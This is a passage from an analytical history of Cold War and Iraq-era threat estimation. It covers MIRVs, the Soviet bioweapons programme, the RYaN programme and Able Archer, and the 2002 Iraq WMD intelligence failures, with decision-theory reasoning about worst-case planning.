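A missile with one warhead might be useless against such a defence. Adding warheads was a cheap answer because the defender had to stop each one separately. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that the United States had to "hedge" against the spread of Galosh to more cities and the conversion of the Tallinn system (quoted in Krepon, *Why MIRV?*). Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, later gave a second reason (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). With MIRVs, more American warheads would survive a Soviet first strike, without the expense of a larger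 missile force that Congress might have refused to fund.

Foster's word "hedge" understated the MIRV programme. A hedge would have meant testing MIRVs, keeping them ready for production and waiting to see whether the Soviet defences spread. Instead, the United States began deploying them in 1970, and by the mid-1970s its ICBMs alone carried about 2,200 warheads.

In 1969 American officials were using an exaggerated view of Soviet missile defences to justify American MIRVs. They were also overestimating Soviet progress on MIRVs, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. The Soviet SS-9, a very large ICBM, could carry three warheads, and President Nixon said that they landed in a pattern matching the layout of Minuteman silos. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that the White House saw Safeguard, its planned missile defence, as the answer to a presumed Soviet MIRV. The draft NIE said the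 SS-9 did not have a MIRV. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed the director of central intelligence to reconsider, and the analysts changed the wording but kept the finding. Within a year or so all the agencies agreed with the analysts.

The two governments then nearly removed the main reason for MIRVs. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site with 100 launchers. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. These limits ended the threat of 7,000 launchers, but the United States kept its MIRVs. An accompanying agreement limited the number of offensive missile launchers but not the number of warheads.

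The negotiators had discussed a ban on MIRVs, but according to Krepon, each side made an offer the other could not accept. The United States, which had already tested its MIRVs, proposed to ban deployment but allow production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union, which had not finished testing, proposed to ban production and deployment, without verification, but allow testing.

From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs on its own ICBMs, many of which were larger than the Minuteman and could carry more warheads. By 1979 almost 500 of these missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads in total, which gave rise to American fears of a window of vulnerability. The United States had adopted MIRVs partly to beat a defence that was never built, and ten years later it was building the MX and Trident II partly in response to Soviet MIRVs.

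### Did American weapons drive the Soviet build-up?

This looks like an arms spiral, but the order of events does not prove that one step caused the next. *MIRV* (1976), an official American history, asked why the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs when neither the United States nor China had extensive missile defences to overcome. Soviet leaders were therefore not reacting to a large American defence. In a passage quoted in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, the history also suggested that American MIRVs may have encouraged the arms race, insofar as Soviet leaders thought the weapons made an American first strike more effective.

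Keith Payne and his co-authors at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that supports nuclear modernisation, reject the claim that American actions drove Soviet ones. Their best evidence is the Soviet build-up after the ABM Treaty of 1972. Supporters of the treaty had predicted that the Soviet Union would need fewer missiles if the United States gave up its missile defences. The United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976, but Soviet long-range nuclear weapons increased from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

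This is good evidence against the prediction that limiting defences would end the build-up, but a poor test of American restraint in general, because the United States was adding thousands of warheads while it gave up its defences. Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a 38 percent fall in American defence spending between 1968 and 1978, but much of that came from the end of the Vietnam War. They also draw on interviews with former officials, some of whom had helped run the policies.

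They do accept that each side influenced the other. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on its arms industry's need for steady production. They also quote a 1981 Pentagon history that rejected general theories of action and reaction but found "complex patterns of mutual influence".

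According to Podvig's documents, Soviet officials and missile designers fought over the future of the missile force between the late 1960s and early 1970s, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". They decided to put missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads in hardened silos so that more warheads would survive an attack. They chose three different missiles when one might have been enough, largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and save money on converting silos. They planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then add no more. They kept to that total even as they changed the mix of missiles, while American analysts were forecasting about 10,000 warheads by 1988.

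Podvig concludes that the inertia of the arms industry drove the build-up more than any plan to win a nuclear war. Internal politics can explain why the Soviet Union built so many missiles of so many kinds. But the decision to protect silos and keep enough warheads for retaliation only makes sense if Soviet planners feared an American attack.

The evidence that the United States was reacting to the Soviet Union is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the reverse. American officials said openly that they were responding to Soviet defences and later to Soviet MIRVs, and in both cases they overestimated the threat. American MIRVs probably affected what type of weapon the Soviet Union built, and perhaps when, but there is little evidence that they determined the number of missiles. The Soviet Union might well have built about as many ICBMs even if American estimates had been perfect.

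After the 1972 agreement capped launchers, the number of warheads could grow quickly only through MIRVs. A ban on MIRVs would have had to come before both sides tested them, when American officials still expected thousands of Soviet defensive launchers. Kissinger had helped decide to go ahead with MIRVs, but in 1983 he wrote, in a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the only adequate solution to the instability was to try to eliminate multiple warheads.

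## Soviet assumptions about the United States, 1969–1983: how a rival reads preparations

While American analysts were misjudging Soviet missiles, Soviet officials were making worst-case assumptions about the United States. They told their own weapons scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their biological weapons programme, which had in fact been shut down. In the early 1980s, Soviet spies looked for signs of a surprise nuclear attack that the United States was not planning. Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders believed in either threat.

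### A ban and a secret programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters and began converting its laboratories to other work. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and other countries, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. A British draft had included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

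A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders had approved a large expansion of their own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that it eventually grew to 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people.

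### Why Soviet officials suspected the Americans

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade on a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, interviewed many of its former scientists. The KGB had required the scientists to attend briefings, where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), the usual story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies.

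The story was plausible. Before 1969 the American programme had given contracts to 73 educational institutions and 181 companies. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured its former buildings, which were being converted into cancer laboratories, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 a US Army journal had published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, so Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American one.

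From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the weapons programme was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the false belief in an American programme "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as Bangor Daily News reported. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the American deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if the deception led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work but not to violate the treaty in the first place.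 The deception does not appear in the Soviet Central Committee papers Leitenberg had seen, but those date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The papers from 1971 are still secret.

### Scientists, generals and the chance of being caught

Soviet scientists and officers had their own reasons for wanting the biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money to catch up with the West in genetics, which the Soviet state had suppressed until 1964. Many former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he did more than anyone to persuade the leadership, and that he saw weapons mainly as a way to get funding. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought biological weapons were pointless in a nuclear age.

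Both men could use the claim of a secret American programme as an argument, whether or not they believed it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily tell the decision-makers. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces and arms industry get money. US Air Force intelligence had done much the same with Soviet strength during the missile gap.

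Soviet leaders also had good reason to expect they could keep the programme secret, since the treaty did not provide for inspections. But the secrecy makes it less likely that fear of American biological weapons was their main motive, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. The Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, and many of the scientists thought the intended target was China. The Soviet Union had also started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one. Suspicion of the Americans probably made the expansion easier to approve and staff, but the Soviet Union might well have expanded the programme without it.

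### Proving that a programme does not exist

Suppose a Soviet official in 1972 thought there was an even chance that the United States had a secret programme. He would have learned little by searching the old military laboratories, because they would have been empty whether the programme had ended or moved.

Suppose instead that inspectors could search all 254 universities and companies that had once held contracts. Assume that any secret programme was in just one of them and that a search would always find it. The inspectors would have to search 226 and find nothing before the official could lower his probability of a secret programme from 50 percent to 10 percent. Real searches would be less conclusive, because laboratories need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines against them, and the drug industry also grows microbes in bulk. Soviet scientists often did offensive and defensive research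 in the same institutes. Missile silos are easier to identify because they have no innocent use and satellites can photograph them.

The Soviet Union wrongly suspected the United States of running a secret biological weapons programme, but was running one itself. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that used the biotechnology industry as cover. Western governments got their first inside account in 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russian officials later went back to calling it purely defensive.

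Longer access can show whether a particular laboratory has stopped weapons research. American and European programmes helped convert Biopreparat's facilities to civilian work, and foreign governments gained enough access to satisfy themselves that the weapons research there had stopped. Russia never opened three military laboratories to foreigners, and in 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether the laboratories were still working on weapons.

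### RYaN and its list of warning signs

In 1981 the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Senior Soviet commanders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. They also feared that the new American MX and Trident II missiles could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, just as Americans feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman.

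Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), based largely on East German and Czechoslovak files, describes the signs that RYaN's designers wanted to monitor. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections to safety. The final list, which Soviet-bloc intelligence agencies completed only in 1986, had 292 items.

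Most of the 292 signs also occur in peacetime. Suppose each had a 2 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others. Soviet intelligence would then see about six signs in an average week, and would see none in only about one week every seven years. Real signs are not independent. A military exercise can produce many of them at once, which makes a false alarm more convincing.

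KGB officers also had little reason to filter out weak evidence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that posts abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Officers who did not expect an attack could therefore fill a file with evidence of one. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) adds that the KGB abandoned its usual caution and proper methods in collecting this information. To interpret the reports, analysts in Moscow needed to know how often each sign appeared in normal times, and which signs their officers had looked for and not found.

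The KGB also planned to combine the evidence by computer. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. According to the model, Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that the KGB meant to use the model to detect when the Soviet Union had become so weak that attacking first might be justified. Members of the same Board had proposed Team B in the 1970s.

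Miles doubts that anyone would have relied on RYaN for such a decision. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the most basic questions about how it would work were still unsettled. Wolf considered RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". But unfinished software would not have stopped officers' individual reports from reaching Moscow. Gordievsky later said that reports from London had reinforced fears in Moscow, according to a passage from the Board's report in a State Department *Editorial Note*.

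### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO held an exercise named Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The November 1983 exercise came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and the first American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

The 1983 exercise had some new features. NATO tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and commanders practised moving to an alternative war headquarters. In the larger series of exercises leading up to it, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. According to Jones and colleagues, some aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

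The Soviet armed forces responded more strongly to this exercise than to earlier ones. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them.

On 5 November Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert for three days. If the alert applied to all of the divisions, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within half an hour. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was too little evidence to justify raising it.

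A month later Perroots received a fuller report, which described an alert in another Soviet air force that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a 1989 memorandum reproduced in the *Editorial Note*, he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. An American alert in response to the Soviet one would have given Soviet commanders a real sign of war to report.

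### How near was war?

Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and explained Soviet talk of war mainly as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected this view in 1990. It thought the Soviet fear was real and that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

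The Board had read hundreds of secret documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials. Miles argues that the story of a near-war depends mostly on Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram that nobody has found. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak military's account of Able Archer takes up little more than a page.

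Soviet leaders also did not behave as if they expected an attack. The Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. In September, when a warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, the officer on duty dismissed the alarm and the General Staff immediately agreed with him.

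Miles's argument from the timing of the Soviet alert is less secure. He says the alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO's simulated war turned nuclear and a real attack would have been easiest to hide. But by the Board's account, most flights remained suspended until the next day. The KGB's archives are also closed, and former Soviet officials may have preferred to remember themselves as calm. The *Editorial Note* by State Department historians concludes that the reasons for the Soviet military reaction remain unclear.

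Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders considered attacking first. But the alert was real, and both Miles and the Board think Soviet leaders feared that the United States was gaining the ability to win a nuclear war. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had said in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He expected them to use military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way. The most likely danger in November 1983 was therefore an accident or a series of alerts that each side read as a threat.

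### Insurance that looks like preparation for war

American officials found Soviet fear hard to believe because they knew that they were not planning an attack. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, knew how preposterous the idea of a nuclear strike was, so he doubted that Soviet leaders could really expect one. But Soviet officers, who could not see American intentions, saw accurate missiles that would be useful both for deterring a war and for starting one, and they saw rehearsals for launching them.

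Soviet precautions caused the same problem in Washington. In June 1984 CIA director William Casey sent President Reagan a list of recent Soviet measures, including calling up more reservists, converting tractor factories to make tanks and no longer lending soldiers to help with the harvest. Casey said these measures were expensive, which made them more likely to reflect real concern than propaganda. But a country planning a war might have taken the same steps, and Reagan found the list "really scary".

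A safety margin therefore does harm beyond the money spent on it if it frightens the rival. That harm is hard to estimate, because the rival may hide or exaggerate its fear. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suggested that analysts set out several explanations for a rival's behaviour and estimate, for each one, how likely it was to be true and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

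The rule for calling up Israel's reserves applies here too. If making an exercise less alarming does 1 unit of harm but would prevent 100 units when the rival is truly frightened, it is worth doing once the chance that the fear is real exceeds 1 percent. Here, though, preparing for the worst case leads to restraint. A planner worried about the worst case for Soviet strength would have wanted more missiles and more realistic exercises, while one worried about the worst case for Soviet fear would have wanted fewer missiles and less realistic exercises. A government cannot do both, so it has to compare how likely each worst case is.

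Some precautions against frightening the other side are easy to take. Before Able Archer, the National Security Council decided that Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not take part, to make clear that the exercise was only a rehearsal. Perroots later proposed holding it at another time of year, because it had coincided with the Soviet holiday on 7 November. Few Soviet aircraft flew then anyway, so American analysts took a week to notice that squadrons were staying on the ground.

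## Iraq, 1991–2003: an overestimate that led to war

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Their main public reason, which turned out to be wrong, was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American overestimates of the Soviet Union had led to extra missiles and may have alarmed Soviet leaders, but the overestimate of Iraq helped to justify a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. American intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq twelve years earlier.

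### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, United Nations inspectors arrived to disarm it. The inspectors and Iraqi defectors revealed that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected.

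Iraq hid most of its work on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until Hussein Kamil, who had directed its military industry, defected in 1995. American analysts remembered how well Iraq had deceived them, but for the rest of the decade they judged that it had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They thought it would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. In 1997 they added that they could not tell whether that period had already begun.

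The inspectors left in 1998, after Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, stopped them from working. At the end of 2000 the agencies still had no firm evidence of a revival. During 2002, analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". In 1990 they had assumed that Iraq had no organised programme because they had seen none. This time they overcorrected, as Israel had after 1973, by assuming from the very little they had seen that Iraq was hiding the rest.

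### The estimate of 2002 and what investigators found

U.S. intelligence agencies gave their conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. It reported its findings in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the accompanying chapters.

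| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted in about December 1998, according to most agencies; a bomb likely by 2007–2009 | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical weapons stock | Probably 100–500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year | Destroyed in 1991, apart from a few old, abandoned munitions |
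| Chemical weapons production | Under way again | No credible sign of it, though Iraq could probably have made mustard gas within three to six months |
| Biological weapons programme | Active, and mostly larger than before the 1991 war | Abandoned by 1996 |
| Mobile biological laboratories | In existence | None found; two suspect trailers were for making hydrogen |
| Smallpox weapons | An even chance | No evidence |
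| Scud-type missiles (650–900 km) | Up to a few dozen | None after 1991 |
| Short-range missiles | Exceeded the UN limit of 150 km | Correct |

The agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They admitted having "little specific information" about the chemical stock, whose size they had inferred largely from Iraq's capacity to make such weapons and from gaps in its accounts of the old ones. With such thin evidence, the estimated range for the stock should have started at zero, as should the range for Soviet missiles in 1960.

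Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate to conclude that Iraq was fully reviving its nuclear program, and the Air Force thought Iraq's new drones were mainly for reconnaissance. But even the State Department believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities. In twelve years no agency had written a paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape UN sanctions.

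### How missing evidence came to count as concealment

The WMD Commission faulted analysts for coming to require proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons. It did not blame them for first assuming that Iraq probably still had some, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. But perhaps only six or seven senior Iraqi officials knew of Saddam's decision to stop, and in 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi sources of any kind.

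The agencies' treatment of some aluminium tubes shows how this worked. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes. CIA analysts thought these were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy, which looks after American nuclear weapons, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Everyone agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts gave this possibility more weight than the evidence about which use was more likely. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable "cover story".

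The Army's rocket specialists had supported the CIA by saying the tubes were too precisely made for rockets. They later admitted they had not known how precise the tubes needed to be for Iraq's rockets or for comparable American ones.

Analysts handled other contrary evidence in the same way. Several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, and intelligence officers took this for disinformation. The main source on mobile laboratories, an Iraqi codenamed Curveball, had made up his story. Satellite pictures from 2001 contradicted it, but analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

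The possibility of deception justifies giving an empty search less weight, but rarely justifies ignoring it. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80 percent likely that Iraq has a secret programme, or odds of four to one. If each search would miss a real programme half the time, each empty search halves the odds, and after three the probability is down to one in three. If Iraq could hide a programme from nine searches in ten, it would take about twenty empty searches to reach the same probability, and more if a single trick could defeat many searches. An analyst who assumes that Iraq can defeat every search stays at 80 percent however many are empty, and one who treats an empty search as a sign of skilful hiding becomes more certain each time.

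Analysts also built one judgement on another and left out the doubts about the first, an error the commission called "layering". Chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. Then Curveball's fabricated reports raised confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and the chemical weapons analysts reasoned that a country hiding those was probably hiding chemical ones too.

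The claim that Iraq had added to its chemical stock in the past year rested on satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots. The activity was probably routine maintenance and supply work. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had also more than doubled, and nobody had told the analysts how much it had grown, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the additional coverage.

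The commission recommended setting up teams to argue against the prevailing view. Some of them would argue for a smaller threat, which the commission noted Team B had not done. It conceded that such teams might not have reached the right answer about Iraq, but they would at least have warned policymakers of another possibility.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, and the easiest way to achieve that was to prove the weapons were gone. But he also regarded Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, as his main enemy. The Iraq Survey Group found that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in that war. He thought they had also helped deter the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. A thorough inspection would have shown Iran that he no longer had any. One source told American intelligence before the 2003 war that Iraq would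 never admit to having none, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East.

Disclosure had also worked badly for Saddam Hussein. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in secret in 1991, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. When it released hidden documents after Hussein Kamil's defection in 1995, inspectors became more suspicious, because the papers showed how much Iraq had held back.

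Saddam did not tell his senior officers until late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. They were surprised, and some still expected chemical weapons to appear when the invasion began. Foreign analysts could hardly have been certain that Iraq had no such weapons when some of its own generals did not believe it, but they could have considered the possibility.

### The one percent rule

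Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1 percent chance of this, he reportedly said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". The journalist Ron Suskind read this account from his book in an interview, PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*. In another, Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he said the rule later guided policy towards Iraq. A review of the book, Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), notes that the administration did not treat every such threat as certain.

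By the *u*/(*u* + *o*) rule, acting on a 1 percent chance that a threat is real is right only if the extra harm from holding back when it is real (*u*) is at least 99 times the harm from acting when it is not (*o*).

The ratio is easy to accept when the response is to question a few scientists, but whether it justifies a war depends on the price. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, estimated that a war with Iraq would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At $60 billion, acting on a 1 percent chance makes sense if the war would prevent a loss of about $6 trillion. A nuclear explosion in a large American city might do that much damage, so the rule was not absurd at the expected price.

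But the 1 percent has to be the chance of the disaster itself. Most of the agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so nobody needed a special rule to take an Iraqi bomb seriously. An attack on the United States was the unlikely part. If Iraq had an even chance of getting a bomb and a 1-in-50 chance of then passing it to terrorists who used it, the chance of disaster was 1 percent.

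Invading Iraq could also make an attack on the United States more likely. In October 2002, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that Iraq seemed to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because they would strengthen the American case for war. It thought Saddam might help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack if he were desperate enough, and would probably attempt attacks on American soil if he thought his regime was about to fall. The agencies had low confidence in these judgements, but a government that treats every 1 percent danger as certain also has to count the dangers created by its own invasion.

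### When attacking on a suspicion can be rational

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Debs and Monteiro built a mathematical model of preventive war and applied it to Iraq. In the model, a weaker state decides whether to invest in a new weapon, which would change the balance of power only after a delay. Its stronger rival can attack during the delay but may not be able to see whether the weaker state is arming. If the stronger state could always see this, there would be no war, because either the weapon would matter too little to fight over or the threat of attack would stop the weaker state from building it.

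When the stronger state cannot see everything, the weaker one may be tempted to arm in secret. In a simplified version of the model, let *c* be the cost of a preventive war and *s* the harm the new weapon would do to the stronger state, and suppose the war would certainly prevent that harm. Attacking is then worthwhile if the probability that the rival is arming exceeds *c*/*s*, just as calling up reserves was worthwhile above a probability of *m*/*L*.

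The weaker state adjusts its behaviour to this threshold. If it armed more often than *c*/*s*, the stronger state would always attack, making arming pointless, but if it armed less often, the stronger state would never attack on suspicion alone, making arming safe. In the only stable result, the weaker state arms with probability *c*/*s* and the stronger one sometimes attacks without knowing whether its rival is arming. If a war does the stronger state a twentieth of the harm it prevents, 19 out of 20 such attacks will hit a state that was not arming.

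This is why Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is not arming. An attack can turn out to be a mistake even if it was rational given what the attacker knew. Their model also explains why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's conventional forces could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies, so *c* was much higher.

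In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), a debate with Debs and Monteiro, the political scientist David Lake replied that uncertainty could not explain the war, because nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They accepted that the administration had demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had no such weapons.

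Lake's other main objection is that a preventive war is rational only if the attacker has estimated its cost sensibly, and the administration did not seriously consider what governing Iraq would involve after Saddam fell. This objection is harder to answer because the model takes the cost, *c*, as given, and the estimate of *c* was one of the worst errors in 2003.

Good inspections are also valuable in the model, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to arm. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. The agencies thought Iraq probably could not build a bomb with its own fissile material before 2007, so a few more months of inspections carried little risk that it would do so in that time. If Iraq obtained the material from abroad, however, they thought it would have a bomb within several months to a year.

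### What the war cost

Household surveys have produced very different estimates of deaths in Iraq. *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group, 2008) estimated 151,000 violent deaths between the invasion and June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. For almost the same period, *Mortality after the 2003 Invasion of Iraq* (Burnham et al., 2006) estimated 655,000 deaths above the number expected without the war, with a range of 393,000 to 943,000. It attributed about 600,000 of these to violence, so the inclusion of non-violent deaths explains little of the gap. The lower estimate comes from a survey of about five times as many households.

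*Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian et al., 2013) estimated 405,000 excess deaths, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000, and at least 56,000 more among families who had left the country. About 4,500 American soldiers also died.

*Blood and Treasure* (Crawford 2023) estimates American spending at $1.79 trillion over twenty years, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. These totals include the later war against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, which not everyone would attribute to the invasion.

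If the war cost $60 billion, a 1 percent chance of a $6 trillion disaster was enough to justify it. At $1.79 trillion, the chance would have had to be about 30 percent, and at $2.89 trillion about 48 percent, even without counting deaths. The agencies had not suggested that an Iraqi attack on the United States was anywhere near that likely. Planners could not have known the final cost in 2003, but they could have allowed for a long occupation. Instead, they combined a worst-case view of Iraq's weapons with an optimistic view of the war.

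### Would a better estimate have prevented it?

Defenders of the decision can point to the Iraq Survey Group's findings that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping sanctions in practice. Iraq earned about $11 billion outside the UN's rules, and it had plans or designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. On this view, the government was right that Iraq would be dangerous later, even though the agencies were wrong about what it had.

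That is an argument for keeping Iraq under pressure, but a weaker one for invading. Investigators found no written plan to revive the programmes, and Iraq's ability to build a bomb had been decaying since 1991. Saddam had held back largely because he feared losing his chance to end the sanctions. Inspections and sanctions were limiting the risk that he would revive the programmes, though other governments were losing patience with these measures.

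Defenders also note that other countries' intelligence services believed Iraq had the weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Debs and Monteiro quote, thought nobody could responsibly have concluded at the time that the programmes had ceased. The WMD Commission accepted this only in part. It thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and much more open about how little they knew.

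The NIE may not have affected the decision to go to war. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested it in September 2002, when the debate about military action was already under way, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a report by that committee. The agencies had never produced an NIE on Iraq's banned weapons before, so the administration had been considering war without one.

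Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, explains why leaders might want such an estimate after making up their minds. Leaders who commit to a disputed policy have an incentive to press intelligence agencies to support it in public, because people assume that the agencies know secrets. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, who all denied that such pressure had changed their judgements. But this finding does not show that the administration needed their estimate to make its decision.

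The belief in Iraqi weapons was much older than the NIE, and it had not led to an invasion in 1998 or 2000. The attacks of September 2001 made American leaders less willing to live with the risk, and they expected a war with Iraq to be easy. The overestimate was therefore not enough by itself to cause the war, but it gave the administration its main public argument. Secretary of State Colin Powell made that argument to the UN Security Council in February 2003. He had tried to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him that intelligence officers seriously doubted Curveball.

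## What the cases show, and the calculation when the rival reacts

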